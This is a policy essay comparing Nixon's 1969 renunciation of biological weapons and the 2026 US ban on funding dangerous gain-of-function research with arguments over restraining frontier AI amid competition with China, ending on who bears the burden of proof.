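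The signatories argue that without gain-of-function research the armed forces couldn't study "strategic biological warfare vulnerabilities" or prepare for an enemy's weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but it still has to know what an attacker could make. It would need to know this even if no rival published gain-of-function studies, because a secret weapons programme or a terrorist group would be enough of a threat.

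The signatories cite smallpox and anthrax as past successes. These are odd examples, because the vaccines against both came from weakened or related microbes, not strengthened ones. A defender also can't make every pathogen an attacker might choose, and publishing the results may help the attacker. Ralph Baric, a University of North Carolina virologist who defends much of this research, told Undark that the drawback of the bird flu experiments was the published template they left for making flu spread between ferrets.

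The public health claim is the most serious of the three, but it is mainly an objection to the wording of the bills. The signatories feared that a ban on "gain of function", which they call a non-technical term, would stop essentially all research on influenza, RSV and SARS. If they were right, Congress had good reason to reject that wording, but it doesn't follow that the disputed experiments are worth doing. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Undark that there had been "very, very few examples" of studies likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told Undark in 2024 that it was funding none. A ban limited to those studies would therefore have barely reduced the United States' scientific lead.

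The signatories supported regulating the research and asked Congress to let the government carry out an oversight policy it had issued that May.

The economic version of the claim has the same problem with scope. *Gain-of-Function Research Is Vital to US Innovation* (Johnson, Silberg and Matthews, 2024), a brief for Rice University's Baker Institute, argues that broad bans would damage American competitiveness in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms to do new things. It projects that the field will be worth $80 billion by 2033. Its examples include cancer treatments, better fertilisers and microbes that clean up polluted soil. None of these requires a more dangerous pathogen, and the brief recommends precisely defining the research that might produce one and having a committee review it.

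Baric comes closer to the strategic argument's premise that others will go on regardless. He worries that restrictions will push virology into countries with looser rules, and that American biotechnology firms will lose the discoveries. Moving an experiment from a careful laboratory to a careless one would make the world more dangerous. But an experiment can only move if somebody abroad will pay for it, and the United States pays for a good deal of the foreign work. For example, the NIH supported the work in Rotterdam in which Fouchier made his bird flu virus.

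People who want stricter oversight also appeal to leadership. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Texas A&M University, presents a new oversight body as a way to "safeguard U.S. leadership in the life sciences". This is plausible, because a pandemic that started in an American laboratory would harm the standing of American biology far more than a slow review process would.

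### The 2014 pause and its national security exception

In October 2014, before ASM wrote its letter, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause followed the bird flu controversy and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) records that the NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying the projects it thought the pause covered.

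According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the head of a funding agency could exempt a project from the pause if it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Anyone seeking an exemption had to show that a particular experiment was urgent, so a general appeal to American leadership would not have been enough.

Officials did think the field had strategic value. Hebbeler's slides explaining the pause, *U.S. Government Policy Regarding Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research*, listed a strong economy and national security among the things that life sciences research supports. Hebbeler worked in the White House science office that had ordered the pause. He and his colleagues could hold this view and still support the pause because, as the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza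 Research* points out, it affected only a small part of federal research.

The government used the pause to work out permanent rules, and the NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to analyse the risks and benefits. In its 2016 report of more than a thousand pages, Gryphon mainly examined benefits to scientific knowledge, surveillance of viruses in the wild, and vaccines and drugs, and considered whether other methods could provide them. Countries can share nearly all of these benefits, so the analysis was close to an ordinary comparison of risk and benefit that did not involve a rival country.

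Some researchers doubted that any such analysis could settle the matter, because data on laboratory accidents are scarce and people differ in how much risk they will accept. Others replied that analysts in other fields routinely work with incomplete data. The government had hoped to finish its review within a year, but the review lasted until 2017, when the government replaced the pause with case-by-case assessment of the riskiest proposals.

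### The race with China in biotechnology at large

People do make the full strategic argument in biology, but about biotechnology as a whole rather than dangerous pathogen research. In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, reported that China was close to dominating the field after treating it as a priority for 20 years. It warned that biotechnology would have a "ChatGPT moment", and that if China got there first, the United States might never catch up. It asked for at least $15 billion over five years.

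The commission's argument closely resembles what politicians say about AI, including the idea of a lead that nobody can reverse. But the commission was thinking of medicines, crops, materials and manufacturing. It also wanted the government to promote safe and responsible research, so it didn't treat safety as something to give up for speed. Someone can accept everything the commission says about China and still think nobody should make bird flu more contagious.

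President Trump's administration took roughly that position. In May 2025, he ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy. The order also ended federal funding for that research in "countries of concern" such as China, Reason (2025) reported. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were paused that year, about half of them on tuberculosis.

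### What the 2026 policy bans

The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July and was released eight days later. It opens with the same claim that ASM had made to Congress, that the country needs life sciences research to maintain "global leadership in biotechnology", biosecurity, and health and agricultural research. The next sentence adds that the benefits of some research clearly don't outweigh the risks, and that nobody, in America or abroad, should do that research "in any circumstance".

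The government bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines with a test in two parts. First, the research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it, or a vaccine against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
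- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The first of these includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or serious farming losses.

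The second part of the test is crucial because a harmless laboratory strain can acquire a new property without threatening anybody. Under a footnote, officials must also weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and drugs against the harm it could do, so the ban is less absolute than "in any circumstance" suggests. Research that might meet the definition can receive funding only after an independent body reviews it and confirms that it doesn't.

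Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens and required extra review for the riskiest proposals. The new definition covers any biological agent. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the ban the first explicit one.

Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in China or other countries of concern, however harmless. Nor may they fund work that institutions and people "of concern" carry out elsewhere outside the United States. In other foreign countries, they may fund research that could pose a threat only if the institution can oversee it to American standards.

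The 2026 policy has a special provision for national security, but it is weaker than the one in 2014, which let an agency head exempt a project from the pause altogether. Agency heads can now ask for a faster review of research that is "critical to national security", or that a declared health or farming emergency requires, if they think its benefits exceed its risks. The reviewers should then finish within 30 days instead of 90. As the policy is written, a national security claim can speed up the review of a project that might fall under the ban, but it doesn't make banned research permissible.

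### What the policy leaves out

Privately funded research is the largest gap. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it needs new legislation to stop dangerous gain-of-function research with private funding. Gryphon estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, according to the Congressional Research Service, though only a small part of it would meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Institutions that take federal money must report any research of this kind that others fund. The 2024 policy had the same gap. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a New York Times essay whose authors urged Congress to extend that policy to everyone.

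A ban on federal funding would have even less effect on frontier AI, because private companies pay for nearly all of it. To slow them down, the government would have to regulate them directly. The pathogen policy is therefore a much weaker precedent for restraining a private industry than for giving up state-funded research.

The government also exempted purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern. The policy applies once someone plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines AI and biology. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone and AI models might replace some dangerous experiments, but a design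 can still help someone make a weapon. In June, Altman and Amodei had signed an open letter in favor of mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, because AI could make it easier for malicious people to get the knowledge needed for biological weapons.

Researchers already use AI to plan this kind of experiment. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, describes Anthropic's disclosure that researchers with disguised accounts had tried to use its Claude models for work on bird flu mutations. Some security experts found this alarming, while the virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work was ordinary virology. The biosecurity expert Gregory Koblentz wasn't surprised that the work took place at state institutions or laboratories with military ties, since the American military also studies diseases that threaten its troops. This somewhat supports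 ASM's biodefence claim because it suggests that other governments are interested in the same pathogens, though it doesn't show that they are building weapons.

The government "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever funds it. Its own ban is unilateral restraint, because the ban doesn't depend on how other countries respond and the government proposed no way to check what they do.

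### Objections, and guidance that is overdue

Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has argued for years that the government should control this research more strictly. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he says officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy's purpose is to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research.

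ASM (2026) objected that the definitions are broad, the penalties high, and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. After a violation, a scientist or university can lose current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for more, which gives a cautious university a strong reason to avoid any research near the line. ASM also warned of harm to national preparedness and security, but this time it didn't mention American leadership. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a prohibition on useful research.

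Scientists worry that the pause covers too much research. 虎嗅网 reports objections that it includes work on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all the flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements.

Those requirements are late. The policy gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, and 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue the rules for their own reviews and funding. In late September, two biosafety experts were still collecting comments on a white paper meant to inform the guidance, according to Pandora Report. No agency appears to have published any guidance by early December. The government had also missed deadlines in the 2025 order, and the policy itself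 came 14 months after that order. In the meantime, the restraint is broader than the policy requires, because projects that would pass the review are also waiting.

### Why the leadership claim carried less weight

One reason is that people claim smaller benefits for it. Politicians say that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, but nobody says this of gain-of-function research. Even its health benefits are disputed. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that the bird flu experiments showed researchers where to look for dangerous mutations, and that wild viruses with those mutations now get priority in vaccine development. Lipsitch disagreed, saying that the experiments gave nobody new information that could be used to make a vaccine or drug. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR,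 the US government's health preparedness office, describes the banned work as having the highest risks "without commensurate benefits".

The biotechnology commission's report makes this explanation more convincing. The strategic argument succeeds for biotechnology as a whole, where an industry is at stake, but fails for experiments that few companies could profit from, even though the country, the rival and the broad field of science are the same.

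A second reason is that an outbreak also harms the country that causes it. If a virus leaked from a laboratory in Wisconsin, Americans would be among the first to catch it. Better virologists might produce a vaccine sooner, but Covid vaccines took about a year, and the disease killed enormous numbers of people in the countries that invented the vaccines. The risks from each country's research also add up, so an American ban makes Americans safer whatever China does. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about an AI that escapes control. Trump accepted that the danger from pathogens was real but has dismissed the concern about AI as a conspiracy.

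Covid probably explains the ban. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* puts the pandemic's death toll at 27 million. Mainstream scientific opinion still favours a natural origin, while several federal agencies, including the CIA, favour a laboratory accident with low or moderate confidence. Many people thought an accident possible, and that was enough to create political support for the ban. There has been no comparable disaster involving AI.

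The suspected laboratory was also in China. The NIH had paid for experiments there in which researchers fitted a bat coronavirus with spike proteins from other coronaviruses, and critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered them. So China came up in this debate as a place where Americans had helped pay for dangerous work, rather than as a competitor about to overtake them. It is hard to argue that a ban helps China when one of the ban's main provisions stops American money from going there.

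Distrust of Chinese laboratories is a weak reason to draw the opposite conclusion, that careful Americans should do the experiments first, because making a dangerous virus safely in Wisconsin does not stop another laboratory from leaking it. AI developers make a similar argument about superintelligence, that careful developers should build it first.

It also matters who made the argument. The New Atlantis blames virologists for treating a political question as a technical one they could settle among themselves, and says they ended up "completely sidelined". Lipsitch complained to Undark that the virologists' published commentaries told the public to stay out. By the time they warned Congress that American leadership was at risk, many of the people they needed to persuade had stopped trusting them. In AI, by contrast, the president and the Treasury secretary make the strategic argument themselves.

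The government may simply have restricted this research because it had little to lose by doing so. The 2025 order paused about 40 projects, mostly in universities, and no large industry depended on them. AI has attracted enormous investment, and AI companies can lobby against rules they dislike. A government that cared only about economic and political losses would also have restricted pathogen research but not AI, so the ban is weak evidence that the actual government weighs catastrophic risk consistently across technologies.

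## The United States gives up biological weapons alone

Armed forces keep weapons to gain an advantage over their enemies, so a weapons programme is a harder test of the strategic argument than university research. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses and similar agents to spread disease. He promised to destroy the American stocks whether or not other countries did the same. The Soviet Union had its own programme and within a few years was expanding it enormously.

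### The review of 1969

By 1969, American work on biological weapons had become a political problem. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), a collection of declassified documents, attributes this to the use of tear gas in Vietnam, the exposure of soldiers to nerve agent on Okinawa, a notorious accident involving dead sheep at an Army test site in Utah, and United Nations efforts to outlaw such weapons. The accidents and the tear gas involved chemicals, but the public and Congress treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review in April. Nixon ordered one in May, and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ran it.

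Scientists were already arguing that the United States should give up biological weapons. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reports that the biologist Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, sent Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risks and limited usefulness. The president's science advisers recommended that the country give up offensive biological warfare altogether and destroy its stocks.

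The reviewers knew very little about the Soviet programme. In an estimate from February 1969, intelligence agencies reported that recent evidence pointed to Soviet development of biological weapons, but they couldn't say which agents the Soviet military had or how much of them. When the National Security Council met on 18 November, Nixon remarked, "I hope we know more about ours than about theirs." The minutes don't record anyone arguing that the Soviet Union would stop if the United States did. In effect, officials accepted the strategic argument's second premise, that the rival would go on regardless, and still decided to stop the US programme.

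### What officials thought the weapons were worth

The main military case for biological weapons was that they would deter an enemy from using them first. Kissinger's briefing notes for an October meeting, published by the U.S. Department of State as *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, call the ideas of biological retaliation and deterrence "doubtful at best". Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, told the council that an attack might take two weeks to produce illness, and that retaliation in kind would take another two weeks to have any effect. Nobody knew how far the disease would then spread.

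Officials also thought the United States already had a better deterrent. The paper that Kissinger gave Nixon before the meeting sets out the view that American nuclear weapons deterred a large biological attack. However, a president might not be willing to start a nuclear war over an epidemic that could be natural. The same doubt applies to retaliation with biological weapons. Laird had said publicly in August that the source of a biological attack could not always be identified, and a country can't retaliate with any weapon against an attacker it can't identify.

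General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for keeping the weapons. He said that agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year (roughly $60 million in today's money). The factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. He also argued that without biological weapons, the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons, which risked escalation, and that nobody could verify what the enemy had.

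This is a reasonable argument for cheap insurance, since it requires only that biological weapons might be worth more than $7 million a year in some future crisis. But Wheeler did not press it very hard. Later in the meeting he said the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and wanted at least a small research programme for defence. Laird, who was responsible for the armed forces, told the council biological weapons had no deterrent quality. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured keeping only defensive research.

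The council treated chemical weapons differently. Wheeler argued that countries had used poison gas only against enemies who had none, citing the Italians in Africa and the Egyptians in Yemen. A paper prepared for the meeting warned that the United States would lose bargaining leverage if it gave up lethal chemical weapons alone. Nixon renounced their first use but kept the stockpile. At a single meeting, the same officials accepted the strategic argument for chemical weapons and rejected it for biological ones, with the same rival in mind and very little information about its stocks of either.

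### A weapon that poorer countries could afford

Nixon may also have wanted to discourage other countries from acquiring biological weapons. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds it plausible that American planners feared hostile developing countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. The review suggests that Nixon, by renouncing them, was deliberately misleading other countries into thinking they had little military use.

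If so, restraint was a way of protecting a strategic advantage. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains little from a second weapon of mass destruction, but it loses a good deal if countries that can't afford nuclear weapons get a cheap alternative. But the summary of the arguments that Kissinger gave Nixon doesn't include this motive. Its case for renouncing the weapons rests on nuclear deterrence, unreliable effects and international law, and officials had much the same doubts in private as they expressed in public. They could sincerely believe both that germs would kill many people and that a nuclear power had no good use for them.

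American research had helped the Soviet programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that Soviet scientists learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American programme, who emphasised spreading pathogens through the air. They also apparently copied American bomblets from technical reports that the Pentagon had carelessly published. Nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work that could already be seen in the American programme before 1969. The American lead had shown the Soviet Union what to build, and Chinese AI labs now learn from American models in a similar way.

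### The research that continued

Nixon's order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (U.S. Department of State, 1969), allowed defensive research, such as work on immunisation and safety measures. It also allowed scientists to study the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where they needed this to decide what defences were required. The CIA would keep monitoring other countries' programmes. Nixon said publicly that these arrangements would protect the country from surprise by an enemy who didn't observe the same restraints.

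The order didn't cover toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Nixon extended it to them in February 1970. Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* treats the two decisions as parts of one process. The armed forces destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972, but the CIA secretly kept a small collection that included 100 grams of anthrax. A Senate committee exposed it in 1975. So even a president who wanted to stop the programme didn't get complete compliance from his own government.

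Defensive research also carried risks. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. Wampler quotes a report that the powder was virtually indistinguishable, in critical technical respects, from what the old American programme had made. The FBI later blamed a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory. A country that continues defensive research in case a rival cheats retains some of the danger it meant to remove.

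### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in the summer of 1969. According to Kissinger's October notes, the United States would have to oppose it unless it limited its own program to defensive research. Nixon's unilateral decision therefore removed one obstacle to an international agreement. The Soviet Union at first opposed a treaty that dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, then changed its position in 1971.

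Countries began signing the resulting Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Leitenberg says the Americans and Soviets removed a ban on research and on-site verification from the British draft, but Kissinger's paper for Nixon had described the draft as having no on-site verification and allowing investigations under UN authority. The signed treaty did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

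The convention formally turned unilateral restraint into matched restraint, but it lacked the means to check compliance that matched restraint requires. Wampler records that in July 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring. The administration doubted that monitoring would work and worried about the effects on defensive research and on companies' confidential information.

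### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had begun work on biological weapons in 1928, when no other country had such a programme. At the end of 1971, a few months before the convention opened for signature, its leaders approved a massive expansion. They wanted to use new genetic engineering methods to make germs hardier, deadlier or resistant to antibiotics and vaccines.

The Soviet programme employed 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. It had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Some sites belonged to the ministries of health and agriculture, and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight factories were kept ready in case of war with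 the United States. Together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order, whereas Wheeler had measured the American stocks in pounds.

Nobody outside Russia knows exactly why Soviet leaders did this, because the documents are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) points to the threats they perceived, the way the Soviet military acquired weapons, and the backwardness of Soviet biology. Biologists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country chose to "play the military card." The biologists' motive had little to do with the United States, so American restraint probably couldn't have removed it.

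American agencies had also undermined the credibility of Nixon's decision, and unilateral restraint can influence a rival only if the rival believes in it. The FBI and the Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after November 1969 they used a double agent to report that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council only found out in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. However, Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports, quoting his and Zilinskas's book, that the messages may have led to a large expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

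Western governments had some warning of Soviet cheating. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. When American diplomats asked about the outbreak, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, 17 years after the treaty opened for signature, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain.

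Discovery didn't end the programme either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times. Leitenberg says Politburo records prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme, which he repeatedly denied. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it. Russia agreed that September to allow access to its military biological sites, but its negotiators then obstructed the talks until they collapsed in 1996. In 2014, Leitenberg wrote that three Ministry of Defence laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

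### What the cheating gained

The Soviet programme was large but produced little that could be used against the United States. By 1990, Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, but the stockpile still contained no genetically engineered strains. The weapons were sprays and bomblets for aircraft. Leitenberg found that these couldn't reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were Europe, NATO forces there, and China.

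Because the Soviet Union denied having biological weapons, it also couldn't openly threaten to use them to deter other countries or extract concessions. The weapons would have been useful only in a war, and the Soviet Union dissolved without fighting NATO. By then, the programme had taken up thousands of skilled people and caused the deadliest biological weapons accident of the Cold War, on Soviet soil.

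Nixon's decision would probably have been sound even if war had broken out in Europe in the 1980s. Soviet commanders could have spread plague or anthrax behind NATO's lines, and the harm might have been terrible. But an American biological arsenal would probably not have deterred them, because a Soviet leader prepared to use germs against NATO was already risking nuclear retaliation. Vaccines, protective equipment and better intelligence would have helped more, and Nixon's policy allowed all of them.

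In the notation used earlier, q, the chance that the rival continues, turned out to be 1. D, the extra loss from letting it lead alone, was still close to zero, because the rival's huge lead in a dangerous technology gave it very little power.

### A successful norm or a warning

Supporters of restraint can reasonably call the outcome a success. The United States gave up weapons that its own officials thought nearly useless, and this made it easier to agree a treaty that more than 180 states have since joined. No government now admits to having biological weapons. Even the Soviet Union took the norm seriously enough to lie about its programme. Leitenberg found that virtually nothing spread from that programme to other countries.

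It is harder to tell how much of this Nixon achieved, because other governments may have avoided biological weapons for the same military reasons he did, with or without a treaty. Iraq also broke the norm in the 1980s, when it made anthrax and botulinum weapons after signing the convention but before ratifying it.

Opponents of unilateral restraint, however, point out that the American example did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop its programme, which it hid behind the treaty for 17 years. Western governments that trusted the treaty may have spent too little on defence against a biological attack. Opponents argue that such a long misjudgement could have been fatal if the technology had mattered more.

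Mauroni adds the military objection that chemical and biological weapons gave commanders an option between conventional force and nuclear war, and he regards hopes for a world without them as naive. He also shows that Nixon's restraint spread further than Nixon intended. Congress continued to treat the two kinds of weapon as one, and the armed forces had great difficulty modernising the chemical weapons Nixon had meant to keep. This is a real loss for anyone who thinks those weapons were valuable, and it gives some support to people who fear that a narrow limit on AI would lead to broader ones.

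The two readings agree more than they seem to. Nixon's decision gives little reason to think that rivals follow a good example, and the convention is a poor model for an agreement with a country that might cheat. But the Soviet cheating did little strategic damage, because biological weapons were of so little use to a country that already had nuclear ones.

### Biological weapons, gain-of-function research and frontier AI

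| | Biological weapons in 1969 | Gain-of-function research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed strategic value | Low | Low, with some use in biodefence | Very high |
| Substitutes | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Safer experiments, for much of the knowledge | None for economic growth; nuclear weapons may still deter an attack |
| Civilian benefit | Almost none from the weapons | Disputed | Large |
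| Who owns the capability | The government | Mostly universities, often with public money | Private companies |
| Harm to the user | Disease may spread to its own people | An escaped virus would probably infect local people first | Severe if people lose control; less certain for a weapon that works as intended |
| Detecting cheating | Very hard | Very hard | Easier for large data centres; hard for improvements in software |

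Low perceived strategic value and the availability of substitutes mainly explain why the United States gave up biological weapons. The best evidence is Nixon's decision to keep chemical weapons. The government owned both kinds of weapon, the Soviet Union was the rival in both, and Soviet stocks of both were hard to check. But Nixon's advisers believed gas could deter a Soviet gas attack, and they expected its effects to be easier to control than those of biological weapons. Low strategic value also helps explain the 2026 ban on federal funding for dangerous pathogen research.

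A weapon's danger to its own side matters partly because it lowers the weapon's strategic value. A general doesn't want a weapon that may infect his own troops, and Nixon justified his decision by citing the "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" of biological weapons. An AI system that its developers can't control resembles biological weapons in this respect. The Nixon precedent therefore applies better to a rule against building such systems than to a rule against advanced AI in general. A government could adopt the narrower rule without deciding that AI has little strategic value, but it would need a way to tell in advance which systems their developers could control. Officials in 1969 agreed that biological weapons were unreliable, whereas AI developers often disagree about whether the next model will be safe.

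The restraint was easy to carry out partly because the government owned the weapons programme and ending it took little away from civilians. Nixon needed only to give orders to his own departments. Hardly anyone outside Pine Bluff and a few laboratories lost their jobs, and researchers could continue working on vaccines. A president who wanted to stop frontier AI would be taking a product from its customers and a business from its investors, and would probably need Congress to pass a law. Attack and defence are also harder to separate in AI, because a model that finds software flaws can be used for either. These differences would make restraint more costly and difficult, but not impossible. Governments already regulate privately owned technologies with large benefits, such as aircraft and medicines.

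For the 1969 decision to guide policy on frontier AI as a whole, the most important change would be for governments to place less value on a lead. They might come to believe that AI spreads too fast for any lead to be decisive, or that they have another means of protecting themselves, as Nixon did. The obvious candidate is nuclear weapons. If these would still deter a country with much better AI, a state that held back would risk losing money and influence, but not its independence. That protection would disappear if a rival's AI could find the state's submarines or disable its missiles. The comparison with 1969 would then fail, because Nixon's choice was easy when he had another means of protection.

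How quickly a country could reverse its decision also matters. Wheeler warned that it would take two to three years to bring Pine Bluff back into production, and the United States could accept that delay because its nuclear forces would protect it. An AI developer that kept its chips and staff could resume much sooner, but that would help little if a rival had already gained a decisive lead.

Verification played almost no part in the American decision to renounce biological weapons. Nixon gave them up before there was a treaty, and the United States then joined a treaty without inspectors, because it had little to lose if others cheated. As long as governments believe that AI will decide who holds power, they won't accept an agreement without a reliable way to catch violations early. Catching them is in one respect more feasible for AI, because a large data centre is hard to hide, while a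 germ weapons factory looks much like a vaccine factory from outside. But AI companies would probably object, as American officials did in 2001, that inspections could expose confidential information.

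## Who has to prove what

People who want to slow frontier AI often hear that they must first show that China would slow down too, or that the United States would stay ahead even if China didn't. That demand puts the burden of proof on them, meaning they must produce the evidence and convince whoever makes the decision. Nixon gave up biological weapons without proof that the Soviet Union would follow.

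### Three parts of a burden of proof

A rule about the burden of proof must specify who has to produce evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens by default if neither side proves its case. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant goes free if it fails. An American company with a new drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) substantial evidence that the drug works, and can't sell it until the FDA agrees.

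The default outcome can favour the side that has to produce the evidence. Until 2016, an American company with a new industrial chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and hand over the safety data it had, but it could start production after 90 days unless the agency stepped in.

The EPA bore almost all of the burden of proof for chemicals already on the market. It spent about ten years building a case against asbestos and banned most uses in 1989. Two years later, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos can cause cancer but held that the agency hadn't shown, as the law required, that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the danger. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the last kind of asbestos still being imported.

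### How a claim about rivals changes each part

Under the strategic argument, AI regulators must show both that a risk is real and that a rule against it won't cause the country to lose its lead.

The argument first changes the default from waiting to proceeding when nobody knows whether a new model is dangerous. With no rival, waiting a few months for better evidence only delays the model's benefits. If a rival is using those months to catch up, waiting also shrinks the country's lead, and letting the developer continue looks like the cautious choice.

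If development is allowed by default, the people who want to stop the developer have to produce the evidence, and some of that evidence is about a foreign country. A company can test its own model, but no regulator can test how quickly Chinese labs would close a gap or what the Chinese government would do afterwards.

Counting strategic advantage also raises the standard of proof. Suppose a proposed rule would prevent 90 units of harm if a danger is real, but would lose 10 units of benefit if it is not. A legislature weighing only these two amounts should pass the rule once it is more than 10% sure that the danger is real. If the rule also loses 40 units of strategic advantage, whether or not the danger is real, that threshold rises to 50%. At 80 units it rises to 90%, and at 90 units no evidence about the danger could be enough to justify the rule.

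This arithmetic is sound if the strategic loss is real. But the estimate of that loss, which its supporters seldom have to prove, has raised the standard from 10% to 50% even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Someone who says that a three-month safety review would hand China the lead is making a factual claim, and a legislator could ask how long the lead is, how much of it the review would use up, and what China would do with the difference.

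Claims like this have been badly wrong before. John F. Kennedy claimed in his 1960 presidential campaign that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies used new satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had.

### Biologists have to show that their work is safe

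American biologists who want federal money for risky experiments face the opposite arrangement. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026, which bars funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, takes them through these steps:

1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the project meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, or might do so, and attests to the answer in writing.
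2. If it might, the researcher and a review panel at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. The panel needs at least five qualified members with no conflict of interest. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they also write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays outside the definition.
3. A single national review body studies these documents and makes a recommendation to the agency, which decides.
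4. Once the work has started, the researcher has to keep checking it. If it may meet the definition, the researcher must halt immediately and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

The policy sets a low threshold for review. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes only outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't specify how sure the national body must be before it clears a project, and leaves that body to write its own criteria. If the researcher never makes a convincing case, the project gets no federal money.

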